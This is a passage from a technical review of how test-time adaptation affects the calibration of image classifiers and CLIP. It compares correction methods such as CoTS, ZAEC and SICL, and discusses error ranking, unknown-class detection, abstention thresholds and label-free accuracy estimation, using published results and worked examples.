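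Starting from prompts trained with CoOp, which had weakened the dispersion methods, made little difference. From those prompts, CoTS lowered TPT's ECE from 17.46% to 5.61%, while SaLS only lowered it to 13.83%. Adding CoTS to methods that were already well calibrated gained almost nothing. On the eleven datasets, it lowered C-TPT's ECE from 5.23% to 4.53% but slightly raised A-TPT's and SoC's, from about 4.3% to about 4.4%. Fillioux and colleagues found a similar pattern when adding SaLS to three dispersion methods on ViT-L/14, where SoC improved least. Whatever the starting point, these corrections bring ECE to roughly the zero-shot level, and they use no information that would reliably lower it further.

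E-CoTS is less strict about accuracy. It mixes the original image's corrected probabilities with the average over the selected views:

$$p = \alpha\, p(\mathcal{A}_1(x); T^\star) + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i\in\Omega} p(\mathcal{A}_i(x); T^\star)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}_1(x)$ is the original image and $\alpha$ is the average cosine similarity between the text features of different classes. When the class descriptions are hard to tell apart, the crops are less trustworthy and the original image gets more weight. Averaging can change the predicted class, so E-CoTS is not guaranteed to preserve accuracy. Accuracy rose by 2.2 points on the ImageNet variants, mostly because of ImageNet-A, where it rose from 54.63% to 60.72%. It fell by 1.2 points on satellite images.

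Jiang and colleagues tested ZAEC on five methods, including DLAE, which adjusts the logits directly. Each cell gives the average ECE with ViT-B/16, first on the eleven datasets and then on the four ImageNet variants.

| Method | Uncorrected | Temperature fitted on source labels | SaLS | ZAEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | 9.31%, 12.09% | 6.31%, 6.74% | 7.61%, 9.97% | 4.67%, 5.64% |
| TDA | 7.47%, 10.93% | 5.87%, 7.05% | 6.14%, 9.33% | 4.36%, 5.59% |
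| DLAE | 13.43%, 21.47% | 4.17%, 10.26% | 8.34%, 16.69% | 3.84%, 6.67% |
| DPE | 17.24%, 22.37% | 7.24%, 10.80% | 11.61%, 18.09% | 4.50%, 6.68% |
| TPS | 24.29%, 28.47% | 12.77%, 14.14% | 20.23%, 25.10% | 7.39%, 8.19% |

ZAEC has the lowest average ECE in every row. SaLS adjusts each image separately, yet its average ECE is higher than the single fitted temperature's in all ten comparisons, so the quality of the per-image reference matters more than merely having one. Jiang and colleagues make the same point by measuring how far each method's logit range is from zero-shot CLIP's. With TPT, ZAEC gives a lower ECE than SaLS, even though SaLS almost closes the gap in logit range and ZAEC leaves a larger one.

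The studies here don't compare ZAEC and CoTS directly, and their figures for uncorrected TPT differ (9.31% and 11.30%), so the gap between 4.67% and 4.28% doesn't show which method is better. ZAEC needs only two sets of logits, so unlike CoTS, it can work with methods that don't create altered views of the image.

ZAEC corrects only the predictions that adaptation sharpened, but this restriction contributed little to its improvement in calibration. On ImageNet and its four variants, TPT's ECE was 11.60% uncorrected, 5.29% when Jiang and colleagues matched the entropy of every prediction, and 5.16% when they matched only those whose entropy had fallen. The corresponding NLLs were 1.67, 1.61 and 1.60. NLL is a proper scoring rule, so its improvement means ZAEC did not lower ECE merely by making all predictions alike.

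### When the zero-shot prediction is poorly calibrated

All three rules assume that the unadapted model's uncertainty is about right. This holds for CLIP on the usual benchmarks, but RN50's zero-shot ECE on ImageNet-A is about 21%, and restoring the zero-shot confidence brings back most of that error. In Liang and colleagues' runs on that dataset, CoTS lowered TPT's ECE from 30.96% to 17.52%, close to the floor of 16.6% calculated earlier for confidence replacement, and SaLS lowered it to 28.10%. CoTS's average ECE over the four ImageNet variants hides this failure. It is 6.87% because the other three values are below 5%.

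Accuracy gains can partly make up for an overconfident reference. On satellite images, the zero-shot RN50 reference had an ECE of 14.76%, and CoTS reduced TPT's ECE to 7.33%, about half that. TPT had raised accuracy from 23.67% to 28.42%, so the same confidence was less excessive. This explains only part of the improvement.

Conventional classifiers are a harder case because the unadapted model is often already badly overconfident on corrupted images. In Kim and colleagues' runs on CIFAR-100-C, Tent raised accuracy but left mean confidence about the same. Restoring the unadapted model's average confidence would therefore change almost nothing, leaving Tent about seven points overconfident.

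A model that only re-estimates the normalization statistics would be a better reference, since it had the lowest ECE in several earlier comparisons. But on ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50, it was about nine points less accurate than Tent, so matching Tent's confidence to that model's well-calibrated confidence would leave Tent underconfident by roughly nine points.

### Confidence that accuracy gains have earned

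The same thing happens on a smaller scale whenever the reference is well calibrated and adaptation improves accuracy. Suppose zero-shot CLIP is right 60% of the time with a mean confidence of 60%, and adaptation raises accuracy to 66%. A correction that returns the mean confidence to 60% removes the warranted increase along with the excess, leaving the model six points underconfident. TPT's gain on the eleven datasets is about one point, so this underconfidence is negligible there. DPE raised accuracy on the ImageNet variants by 6.7 points, from 57.19% to 63.87%, so a mean confidence that matched zero-shot CLIP's accuracy would be about 6.7 points too low for DPE.

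Jiang and colleagues single out Caltech101, where DPE's sharpening had corrected zero-shot CLIP's underconfidence. ZAEC undid the correction and raised DPE's ECE from 1.69% to 5.38%. On both Caltech101 and Pets, ZAEC raised ECE for four of the five methods and lowered it only for TPS, which had sharpened far too much. CoTS has the same weakness, and raised TPT's ECE on Caltech101 from 4.36% to 6.13% in Liang and colleagues' runs. Adapted CLIP is right about nine times in ten on these easy datasets, so the harm is a few points of underconfidence, which is usually safer than overconfidence.

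Adaptation can improve accuracy only on images where it changes the answer, so extra confidence in an unchanged answer reflects no gain in accuracy. TPT's whole gain of 4.2 points on ImageNet-A came from the 17% of images on which its answer differed from zero-shot CLIP's. On those images, TPT's accuracy must have been about 24 points higher than zero-shot CLIP's. The same calculation for DPE gives about 26 points on 39% of the images. When the answer changes, the zero-shot confidence is a poor guide to the new answer because it describes a different class.

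All three rules treat the two groups the same way. A rule that treated them differently might keep more of the useful confidence, but it would need a way to judge the changed answers without labels. Jiang and colleagues leave adaptive references for future work.

### Agreement across changes of style

SICL (style invariance as a correctness likelihood), the method in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, estimates how likely an answer is to be right by checking whether the adapted model repeats it when the image's style changes. It uses no reference model, and it discards the softmax confidence instead of rescaling it.

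"Style" here means the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the network's first-layer features. Earlier work on image style transfer had linked these statistics to texture and color. "Content" means the features after subtracting each channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

1. Add random noise to the means and standard deviations, put the content back, and pass the altered features through the rest of the network. Repeat this 20 times.
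2. Compute $\gamma_{\text{style}}$, the share of these variants that get the same class as the original image.
3. Make another 20 variants in which the noise goes into the content, and compute $\gamma_{\text{content}}$ in the same way.
4. Report the confidence $(1 - \gamma_{\text{content}})\,\gamma_{\text{style}}$.

If 18 of the 20 style variants keep the class and 16 of the 20 content variants change it, the confidence is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. The content term guards against collapse, where the model gives every image the same class. A collapsed model keeps its class across all style variants, so the style term alone would give it 100% confidence. It also keeps its class when noise destroys the content, so the content term and the confidence are both zero.

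The team compared SICL with PseudoCal and MC dropout. PseudoCal fits a temperature on blends of unlabeled test images, using artificial labels, and MC dropout averages predictions made with random units switched off. The table gives ECE averaged over twelve combinations of network and adaptation method, first for streams with one corruption and then for streams with changing corruptions.

| Correction | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
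|---|---|---|
| Temperature fitted on source labels | 21.9%, 18.3% | 13.8%, 44.4% |
| PseudoCal | 13.9%, 15.4% | 13.5%, 19.5% |
| MC dropout | 13.8%, 15.9% | 12.8%, 12.4% |
| SICL | 7.7%, 7.1% | 6.8%, 5.5% |

SICL had the lowest ECE in 63 of 72 settings, and unlike the fitted temperature it did not get worse when the corruption kept changing. On ImageNet-C, ten of the twelve published values for the fitted temperature are identical in the two kinds of stream although the accuracies differ, which suggests a copying error. SICL's lead is also smaller on ImageNet-C, where its ECE is 10.7% and 8.4%, against 14.8% and 10.9% for PseudoCal.

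In a separate test on CIFAR-10-C, disturbing the content and using agreement as confidence gave more than four times the calibration error of disturbing the style. Taking the style from the network's last block, where features carry more content, also raised ECE considerably. Five variants were enough to keep average ECE under 10%.

SICL avoids the problem of a badly calibrated reference, but a network can still repeat the same mistake under every change of style, as described in the previous section. The formula also doesn't guarantee that the product equals the probability of being right. An easy image gets a low confidence if its class survives heavy content noise. If all 20 style variants and 12 of the 20 content variants agree, SICL reports 40%. Its confidence matched accuracy in tests on artificial corruptions, which mostly change an image's style and leave its content recognizable.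 The team also chose settings for every method, including SICL, on Gaussian noise, one of the corruptions in the test, and an operator without labels could not repeat that search.

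## Whether adapted confidence still separates right from wrong and familiar from unfamiliar

The corrections in the previous section bring a model's confidence back in line with its accuracy. But someone who has time to check only the least confident tenth of the answers needs wrong answers to get lower confidence than right ones. The same answers stay in that tenth if adaptation inflates every confidence but keeps the order. If adaptation scrambles the order, correcting the average confidence won't bring the wrong answers back to the bottom.

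### Scale and ranking

AUROC measures how well confidence ranks predictions, whereas ECE measures errors in its scale. For right and wrong answers, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The ten invented predictions in the first section include six right answers and four wrong ones, which make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 17 of them, so AUROC is 70.8%.

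Halving each confidence's distance from 100% turns 44% into 72% and 97% into 98.5%. Mean confidence rises from 73.6% to 86.8% while accuracy stays at 60%, so ECE rises from 15.2% to at least 26.8%. AUROC remains 70.8% because the predictions keep the same confidence ranking.

Calibration can also improve while confidence gets worse at separating right predictions from wrong ones. Histogram binning is a calibration method that replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin. With bins of width 0.2, it gives six of the ten predictions a confidence of 50% and the other four 75%. ECE on these ten predictions falls to zero, but AUROC falls to 62.5% because many predictions are now tied. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) reports that histogram binning also lowered AUROC on real classifiers.

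### Sharpening can change the order

Dividing all logits by one temperature might seem to affect only the scale, but it can also change which of two images gets the higher confidence. Let $g_j$ be the gap between the top logit and the logit of another class $j$. As *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) shows, the confidence at temperature $T$ is

$$p_{\max} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j} e^{-g_j/T}}$$

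With two classes, the image with the larger gap between its logits has the higher confidence at every temperature $T$. With three or more classes, changing $T$ can change which of two images has the higher confidence. One class with a logit close to the largest can lower confidence as much as several classes with much smaller logits, and which effect is larger depends on $T$.

| Logits | Gaps to the top logit | Confidence at $T = 1$ | Confidence at $T = 0.5$ |
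|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, −10 | 1 and 13 | 73% | 88% |
| 3, 1.4, 1.4 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 71% | 92% |

Lowering the temperature shrinks the probability of a class that scores far below the top one faster than that of a class that scores close to it, so the second image's confidence overtakes the first's at a temperature of about 0.87. The predicted classes stay the same, but sharpening has made the ranking worse if only the first prediction is right and better if only the second is right.

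Changing the temperature can reverse which of two images has the higher confidence, but it isn't clear how often this matters. The 2025 paper argues that it affects only a "vanishingly small subset" of inputs, because the sums in the formula would have to be exactly equal. But that equality only describes images that tie at one particular temperature. Any pair that ties at a temperature between the old and new ones can end up in the opposite order, and there may be many such pairs.

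*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) contains a four-class example in which rescaling the logits noticeably changes how well confidence identifies errors. Since no scale is the natural one, a developer could make a confidence score look better or worse just by rescaling. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) uses this effect by choosing the temperature that gives the best ranking on labeled data, which an operator adapting on unlabeled data cannot do. The paper also notes that a shared temperature does not change how examples rank by their largest logit or by the gap between their two largest logits.

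### A separate temperature for every image

CoTS and ZAEC, the corrections that match the zero-shot confidence or entropy, choose a new temperature for each image, so they can change how images rank by confidence even with two classes. Suppose two images have logit gaps of 1.5 and 1 before adaptation, which give confidences of 82% and 73%, and gaps of 2 and 3 afterward, which give 88% and 95%. With two classes, restoring the entropy also restores the confidence, so the corrected confidences are 82% and 73%, and the first image again ranks above the second.

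A correction that matches the adapted model's confidence to zero-shot CLIP's on the image itself generally ranks the adapted answers by zero-shot CLIP's confidence. CoTS departs from this somewhat because it fits the temperature on altered views. Ranking by zero-shot CLIP's confidence may help if adaptation damaged the ranking and hurt if adaptation improved it.

Jiang and colleagues report accuracy, ECE and NLL for ZAEC, and Liang and colleagues report accuracy, the Brier score and three versions of ECE for CoTS. Neither team reports AUROC, though a medical example suggests that they should. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) uses a separate temperature for each of five groups of test images, and cautions that pooling the groups can give a noticeably different ranking result from averaging the five separate results.

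Liang and colleagues' Brier scores allow a rough check on CoTS. For a model with accuracy $a$, the Brier score of its confidence is

$$a(1-a) + \text{calibration error} - \text{separation}$$

where the calibration error is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, and separation measures how much accuracy varies between confident and unconfident answers. On ImageNet, zero-shot CLIP had an accuracy of 66.72% and a Brier score of 16.44%, while TPT with CoTS had 68.91% and 16.61%. Subtracting each Brier score from $a(1-a)$ leaves 5.8 points for zero-shot CLIP and 4.8 for CoTS. Calibration error probably explains little of the difference, since both ECEs were below 4%. (The published values are too low to be sums over all classes, so this calculation treats them as scores for the predicted class alone.)

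The corrected confidence seems to separate right answers from wrong ones slightly less well than zero-shot CLIP's confidence does for its own answers. This doesn't necessarily mean that adaptation did harm. CLIP was probably uncertain about the images where TPT turned a wrong answer into a right one, so the gain in accuracy adds right answers with low confidence.

### Right and wrong answers after long adaptation

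The clearest evidence that adapted confidence can lose most of its ability to separate right from wrong predictions comes from a very long adaptation run. In *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization*, Lee, Das and colleagues (2023) ran Tent through the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C 50 times without a reset. Afterward, the model's confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 58.29%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

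They then tried a different score, the change in confidence relative to the original model. For each image, they took the class that the original model predicted and subtracted its original probability from its adapted probability. This score had an AUROC of 89.42%.

Suppose the original model gives one image a 70% probability of "ship" and another a 70% probability of "dog". After adaptation, it gives the first 95% for "ship" and the second 95% for "cat" and 4% for "dog". The adapted confidence is 95% for both images, but the probability of the originally predicted class rose 25 points for the first and fell 66 points for the second.

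Lee and colleagues attribute the result to shared parameters, which let the gradients of other images outweigh an image's own. Among images with the same predicted class, they found that the gradients of correctly classified images pointed in similar directions, while those of misclassified images pointed in different directions. Confidence therefore tends to rise on images whose gradients agree with the majority and fall on the rest. As adaptation continued, more images lost confidence, and a growing share of them were misclassified.

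The original model is also a useful reference because it stays fixed, so repeated sharpening can't inflate its confidence. But much of its advantage came from how badly the adapted model had deteriorated. After 50 rounds, Tent's error rate was 45.84%, compared with 18.27% for the original model, so a disagreement between the two was strong evidence that the adapted model was wrong. After a single round, Tent's error rate was 12.56%, better than the original's, and a disagreement could often mean that Tent had corrected the original model's error. The AUROC of 89.42% should not be expected when a model has adapted successfully.

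Later work on a different kind of model shows that confidence can be weak at separating right answers from wrong ones even before adaptation. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tests Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a language model that also accepts images, on questions about photographs. The model's confidence predicted whether its answer was right with an AUROC of 68.4% on clean images and 58.8% on noisy ones. Noise turned 168 right answers into wrong ones, and in every case the model scored a wrong option higher than the correct one, by 0.258 on average. The paper did not test entropy minimization, but a method that raises confidence in the leading option would reinforce these mistakes.

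The mechanism that Lee and colleagues describe probably wouldn't help here either. It needs the same classes to recur across images, so that many images of ships together show what a ship looks like. In a multiple-choice test, option A means something different in each question.

*To Adapt or Not to Adapt?* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the agreement between zero-shot predictions for altered views of an image to decide whether to run TPT on it. This score's average AUROC on ImageNet and its variants is 89.42%, which happens to match the 2023 figure, but it is for detecting adaptations that leave the answer's correctness unchanged or turn a right answer into a wrong one. On ImageNet and EuroSAT, more than 90% of TPT's adaptations were of this kind. The score can't separate right answers from wrong ones, because an image that CLIP assigns to the same wrong class in every view scores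 as high as one it always classifies correctly.

Skipping 85% of the adaptations on ImageNet gave slightly better accuracy than running them all (69.03% against 68.88%) in a third of the time. Skipping could still make confidence worse at separating right predictions from wrong ones. The skipped images keep their zero-shot confidence, while TPT inflates confidence on images whose views disagree, which are probably the harder ones.

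### Images from unknown classes

A deployed model will also receive images of objects that belong to none of its classes. Out-of-distribution detection means recognizing these images, usually by the model's low confidence on them. AUROC is then the probability that the model is more confident on a random image from a known class than on a random image from an unknown one.

Sheng and colleagues tested this on CLIP's RN50 model by removing half the classes from each of ten datasets and treating images from those classes as unknown. The table also lists each method's ECE on the same ten datasets with all classes present.

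| Method | AUROC, known against unknown | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 66.20% | 5.70% |
| C-TPT | 65.57% | 6.61% |
| TPS | 65.10% | 21.16% |
| TPT | 64.60% | 11.30% |
| ZERO | 63.62% | not reported |
| R-TPT | 63.60% | 11.32% |
| MTA | 63.54% | 12.20% |
| RLCF | 62.08% | 20.26% |

All seven episodic methods made detection worse on average, and TPT did so on each of the ten datasets, so the effect is unlikely to be chance. It is also small, with most methods losing less than three points of AUROC relative to zero-shot CLIP, which was already a weak detector. ECE is a poor guide to the size of the drop, since TPS and RLCF had similar ECEs but RLCF lost almost four times as much AUROC.

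Some individual datasets are exceptions. C-TPT improved detection on Caltech101 and EuroSAT, and TPS improved it slightly on Pets. On aircraft, zero-shot CLIP's AUROC was only 31.04%, so unknown aircraft usually got a higher confidence than known ones. One possible reason is that CLIP divides its probability among several similar aircraft models when it sees a known one. ZERO raised the AUROC on that dataset to 44.43%, which is still below the 50% expected from guessing.

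Entropy minimization is badly suited to unknown objects because the softmax has no "none of these" option. The probabilities of the known classes must add up to one, and the loss is lowest when a single class has probability one. For example, a classifier trained only on cats, dogs and foxes might give a photo of a cat probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a photo of a horse 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. The table shows how its confidence changes when adaptation multiplies all the logits by the same factor.

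| Factor | Confidence on the cat | Confidence on the horse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 97% | 62% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 94% |

A 50% confidence threshold would have rejected the horse at first but not after sharpening. The cat still ranks above the horse in every row, so for this pair only the scale of the confidence scores has worsened. The ranking breaks down when updates affect images unequally, or when sharpening reorders them as in the earlier table.

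Lee and colleagues mixed corrupted CIFAR-10 images with an equal number of house-number photographs, corrupted in the same ways, and again ran Tent for 50 rounds. The adapted model's confidence barely separated correctly classified images from house numbers, with an AUROC of 50.83%, where 50% is chance. The change in confidence relative to the original model separated them better, with an AUROC of 83.50%, but a threshold that kept 95% of the correctly classified images would still have let through 54% of the house numbers. By then Tent had collapsed, with an error rate of 85.22% on the known images, close to the 90% of random guessing.

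### How unknown images spoil online updates

An online method also learns from unknown images that it fails to identify as unknown. Lee and colleagues measured the resulting damage by counting errors on only the known images after one round of CIFAR-10-C.

| Method | Error, known images alone | Error, half the stream unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 18.27% | 18.27% |
| New normalization statistics only | 14.49% | 15.73% |
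| Tent | 12.56% | 27.80% |
| EATA | 12.39% | 25.52% |
| Tent with Lee and colleagues' filter | 12.39% | 14.94% |

Unknown images distort the means and standard deviations that the model estimates from each batch, but this added only about one point of error. The entropy loss caused most of the damage. When it makes the model more certain that a house number is, for example, a truck, it changes scales and shifts that the model also uses for real trucks and cars. When half the images in the stream were unknown, Tent did worse than no adaptation.

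EATA's rule of learning only from low-entropy images gave little protection, because unknown images can also have low entropy. Lee and colleagues' filter applies the entropy loss only to images where the adapted model assigns the original model's predicted class at least as much probability as the original model did. This requires a frozen copy of the original network and an extra pass through it for each image. In their test, the filter raised processing time from 18 to 27 milliseconds but added almost no memory.

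Unknown images did less harm to online methods that adapt CLIP. Sheng and colleagues found that, for most of these methods, unknown images in the stream only slightly lowered accuracy on known classes. The largest losses were 2.07 points for DPE and 1.20 points for OnZeta, which tracks the labels it has assigned and learns image-based class vectors. Most of these methods keep CLIP's encoders fixed, so an unknown image can corrupt stored features but not the network that produces them.

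### Raising entropy on suspected unknowns

Skipping suspicious images prevents them from doing harm but does not make them easier to detect. Open-set adaptation methods go further and push the two groups apart. *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) introduces UniEnt, which first splits each batch into images that probably belong to known classes, $A$, and images that probably don't, $B$. In outline, its loss is

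$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} H(p(x)) \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} H(p(x))$$

with $\lambda$ a weight. The first term sharpens predictions for suspected known images, as Tent does. The second flattens predictions for suspected unknowns toward equal probabilities.

*Towards Robust Multimodal Open-set Test-time Adaptation via Adaptive Entropy-aware Optimization* (2025) reports that, in models that combine several kinds of input, adaptation methods that produced a larger difference in entropy between known and unknown images tended to get better results. Tent failed to widen the difference because it lowers entropy on every input. The paper's own method, AEO, uses each input's entropy to determine whether to raise or lower it, and how strongly.

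These methods depend on how they first sort images into known and unknown. If UniEnt puts a blurred photo of a cat in the unknown group, the loss makes the model less certain about that cat and, through the shared parameters, about similar ones. If it puts a house number in the known group, the loss makes the model more confident about it, just as Tent would. Where the split relies on the model's own outputs, an early mistake makes the same mistake more likely in the next batch. UniEnt+ reduces the problem by replacing the hard split with weights, so a doubtful image has less influence in either direction. Operators have no labels with which to check AEO's entropy threshold.

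*A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy for Open-Set Test-time Adaptation* (2026) measures the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10-C with house numbers as the unknown class. Accuracy on unknown images is the share of them the method rejects, and mixed accuracy is the average of the two columns before it.

| Method | Accuracy on known images | Accuracy on unknown images | Mixed accuracy |
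|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 85.26% | 0.00% | 42.63% |
| UniEnt | 68.50% | 77.04% | 72.77% |
| UniEnt+ | 70.60% | 73.47% | 72.04% |

Tent has no rule for rejecting an image, so it labels every house number as an animal or a vehicle. UniEnt rejects about three quarters of them, but its accuracy on the classes it was trained to recognize is almost 17 points lower than Tent's. The mixed accuracy favors UniEnt because half of the test images are unknown. If both methods kept the same accuracy on known and unknown images at other proportions, Tent would give more correct responses overall when fewer than about 18% of the images were unknown. An operator who considers missing an unknown image worse than rejecting a known one would prefer UniEnt at a lower proportion.

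The paper also tests a simpler change that needs no first guess. It replaces Tent's softmax with sigmoid outputs, so the class probabilities don't have to add up to one and a model can give every class a low probability. This version was slightly less accurate than ordinary Tent on known images. It separated known from unknown images clearly better than Tent, but not as well as UniEnt. The mixed accuracy comparison used the best threshold for each method, which requires labels to find.

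## Abstaining and making decisions with adapted confidence

A system that is allowed to abstain usually decides whether to answer by comparing its confidence with a threshold. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes this approach in medical imaging, where a physician reviews the images on which the model has low confidence. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), a study of vision-language models on brain scans, traces the formal trade-off between errors and abstentions to Chow's reject option.

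The threshold follows from the costs. Let an error cost $c_e$ and an abstention cost $c_a$. If an answer is right with probability $p$, giving it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_e$, so answering is cheaper than abstaining when

$$p > 1 - \frac{c_a}{c_e}$$

If an error has a loss of 10 and an abstention has a loss of 1, the system should answer only when $p$, the actual probability of being right, is above 0.9. The system has only the model's confidence to use in place of $p$, so this rule works only if the two agree around the threshold.

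### A worked case

In an invented example with 1,000 inputs, those two costs and a threshold of 0.9, adaptation raises the model's overall accuracy from 60% to 63% but also pushes many more predictions over the threshold.

| | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers above the threshold | 300 | 550 |
| Share of those that are right | 92% | 78% |
| Cost of wrong answers | 24 × 10 = 240 | 121 × 10 = 1,210 |
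| Cost of abstentions | 700 | 450 |
| Total cost | 940 | 1,660 |

Always abstaining would cost 1,000, so the adapted model is worse than having no model. If the system had to answer every input, adaptation would instead reduce its cost from 4,000 to 3,700, because its decisions would not depend on the confidence.

The increase in loss comes from the answers that adaptation pushes over the threshold. If the original 300 still pass and are still 92% right, the other 250 contain 97 errors and are only 61% right. Answering them gives a loss of 970, while abstaining would have given 250, and the difference accounts for the whole increase of 720.

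The change can also be abrupt. In the simplified stream from the third section, every image had a 60% chance of being classified correctly, and each update raised the model's confidence. If we continue that calculation, confidence is 89% after eight updates and just over 90% after nine. The system abstains on every image until the ninth update and answers every image afterward, so its cost per 1,000 images jumps from 1,000 to 4,000.

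### Why the operator can't just raise the threshold

In the worked case, a higher threshold that accepted only the original 300 answers would bring the cost back to 940. Finding that threshold requires labels. *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (2023) describes the usual procedure of choosing the threshold that reaches a desired accuracy or share of answers on held-out labeled examples. As with temperature scaling, those examples come from the original distribution, and the operator has no labels for the new data.

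Only the share of inputs answered can be measured without labels. An operator could raise the threshold until 300 inputs pass again, but 300 is the right number only if the new data are as easy as the old. If 80% of the 300 most confident answers on the new data were right, the total penalty would be 1,300, and abstaining on every input would still give a lower penalty.

The operator may not know whether to raise or lower the threshold. In Kim and colleagues' runs on foggy images, Tent left one network overconfident and another underconfident. Raising the threshold for the underconfident network would only add needless abstentions. An online method also keeps changing the model, so a threshold that works at first may later be wrong.

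A confidence threshold can fail even without adaptation if the mix of classes changes, a problem that *Answer or Defer?* raises for deferral in medicine. Suppose a model is calibrated on patients of whom half have a disease, and it gives a patient a 90% probability of having it, which is odds of 9 to 1. In a population where one person in ten has the disease, the prior odds are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1, so the same evidence gives even odds, or 50%. Entropy minimization adds further error by sharpening the predictions.

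### Accuracy above a threshold

Fillioux and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP with four prompt-tuning methods: TPT, C-TPT, O-TPT and their own SoC, which spreads out the class descriptions. At each of a series of confidence thresholds, they measured accuracy on only the predictions above the threshold. SoC was more accurate than the other three prompt-tuning methods at every threshold, often by 5 to 10 points, but it only matched zero-shot CLIP, which was not adapted.

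Most of that gap must come from the confidence scores. With a threshold of zero, all five methods answer everything, and their average accuracies on the eleven datasets are within 1.2 points of one another (71.1% to 72.3% with ViT-L/14). For someone who must pick a threshold in advance, the experiment is a good reason to avoid plain TPT but a weak reason to adapt at all, since the unadapted model did just as well on the answers that passed.

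Fillioux and colleagues do not report the share of images that pass each threshold. Without it, accuracy above a threshold can be misleading. With the costs above, a model that answers 100 of 1,000 inputs and gets 98% of them right has a total cost of 920, while one that answers 600 and gets 94% right has a lower total cost of 760.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) therefore defines two quantities. Coverage $\phi$ is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk $r$ is, in the simplest case, the error rate on those answers. The average cost per input depends on both:

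$$\text{cost} = c_e\,\phi\,r + c_a\,(1-\phi)$$

In the worked case, $\phi = 0.3$ and $r = 0.08$ before adaptation, which gives 0.94. After adaptation, $\phi = 0.55$ and $r = 0.22$, which gives 1.66.

The missing coverage also makes the SoC result hard to interpret. TPT inflates confidence, so it probably answers more images at each threshold than SoC, including harder ones. Its accuracy above the threshold would then be lower even if it ranked images by confidence as well as SoC. Plotting risk against coverage would settle this, because it compares the methods when they answer equal shares of the images. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a thesis on selective prediction, describes a common summary, the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage. That area depends only on how confidence orders the predictions, so it would not reflect the failure in the worked case, where the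 order may be intact and the threshold is wrong. A study of abstention after adaptation needs to report both the curve and the point on it that a fixed threshold selects.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Mean confidence is an unreliable estimate of accuracy once adaptation has sharpened the predictions. Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2024), in *AETTA*, tried to replace it with a measure based on disagreement.

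AETTA runs each batch through the adapted model several times with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and counts how often these runs predict a different class from the full model. The rate of disagreement equals the error rate if the runs behave like independent draws from the same family of models and their votes are calibrated. Suppose 70% of the runs classify an image as a cat and 30% as a dog, and that images with this split are cats 70% of the time and dogs 30% of the time. Two random runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%. A random run is wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, which is also 42%.

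The assumption about calibrated votes fails in exactly the cases that matter most. When Tent collapsed on a changing stream, its confidence rose as accuracy fell, and its predictions piled up on a few classes. The dropout runs then agree on the wrong answer, and the estimated error is far too low. AETTA corrects for this by multiplying the disagreement by

$$b = \left(\frac{E^{\text{avg}}}{E^{\max}}\right)^{-3}$$

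where $E^{\text{avg}}$ is the entropy of the average prediction over the whole batch and $E^{\max}$ is its largest possible value. (Here high entropy is a good sign, because it means that the batch as a whole contains many classes.) With 100 classes, a model that spreads its predictions evenly over only ten of them has a ratio of 0.5, so $b$ is 8. A disagreement of 10% then becomes an estimated error of 80%.

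The table gives the error of the accuracy estimates in percentage points, averaged over six adaptation methods. Each method was applied to one type of corruption at a time.

| Dataset | Mean confidence as the estimate | AETTA |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 25.4 | 8.6 |
| ImageNet-C | 21.7 | 9.6 |

Mean confidence had its largest error with Tent on a continuing stream. On CIFAR-10-C, the error was 6 points when Tent adapted to each corruption separately and 41 points when Tent went through all 15 without a reset.

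With EATA on CIFAR-100-C, AETTA's estimates were off by 20 points. Its correction treats a narrow range of predicted classes as a sign of failure, so it would also penalize a good model on a stream that actually contains few classes, such as footage from a traffic camera that sees mostly cars. And because the correction multiplies the disagreement between dropout runs, it can't help if every run gives the same wrong answer.

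AETTA's accuracy estimate for a whole batch is useful for deciding whether to keep the adapted model. AETTA reset the model to its original state whenever the estimated accuracy dropped suddenly or kept falling. This raised accuracy by 11.7 points, 3.0 more than the best alternative, which used information about when the corruption changed. The estimate is less useful for abstention, which needs a probability for each image. An operator could raise the temperature until mean confidence matches the estimate, but any error in the estimate would carry over to the confidence. With a 9-point error, a set of answers that is 83% accurate could have a mean confidence of 92%.

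### Deciding whether to adapt

In *To Adapt or Not to Adapt?*, Jiang and colleagues found that confidence is a poor guide to which images to adapt to, although uncertain images might be expected to gain the most. A confidence score separated the few TPT adaptations that turn a wrong answer into a right one from the rest with an average AUROC of 60.9% on ImageNet and its variants. An energy score computed from the logits had 57.2%.

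The likely reason is that low confidence identifies images the model may get wrong, and TPT leaves most wrong answers wrong. The paper's own score, the agreement between altered views from the previous section, reached 89.4%. This score is low when the views point to another class, which is when TPT can change the answer.

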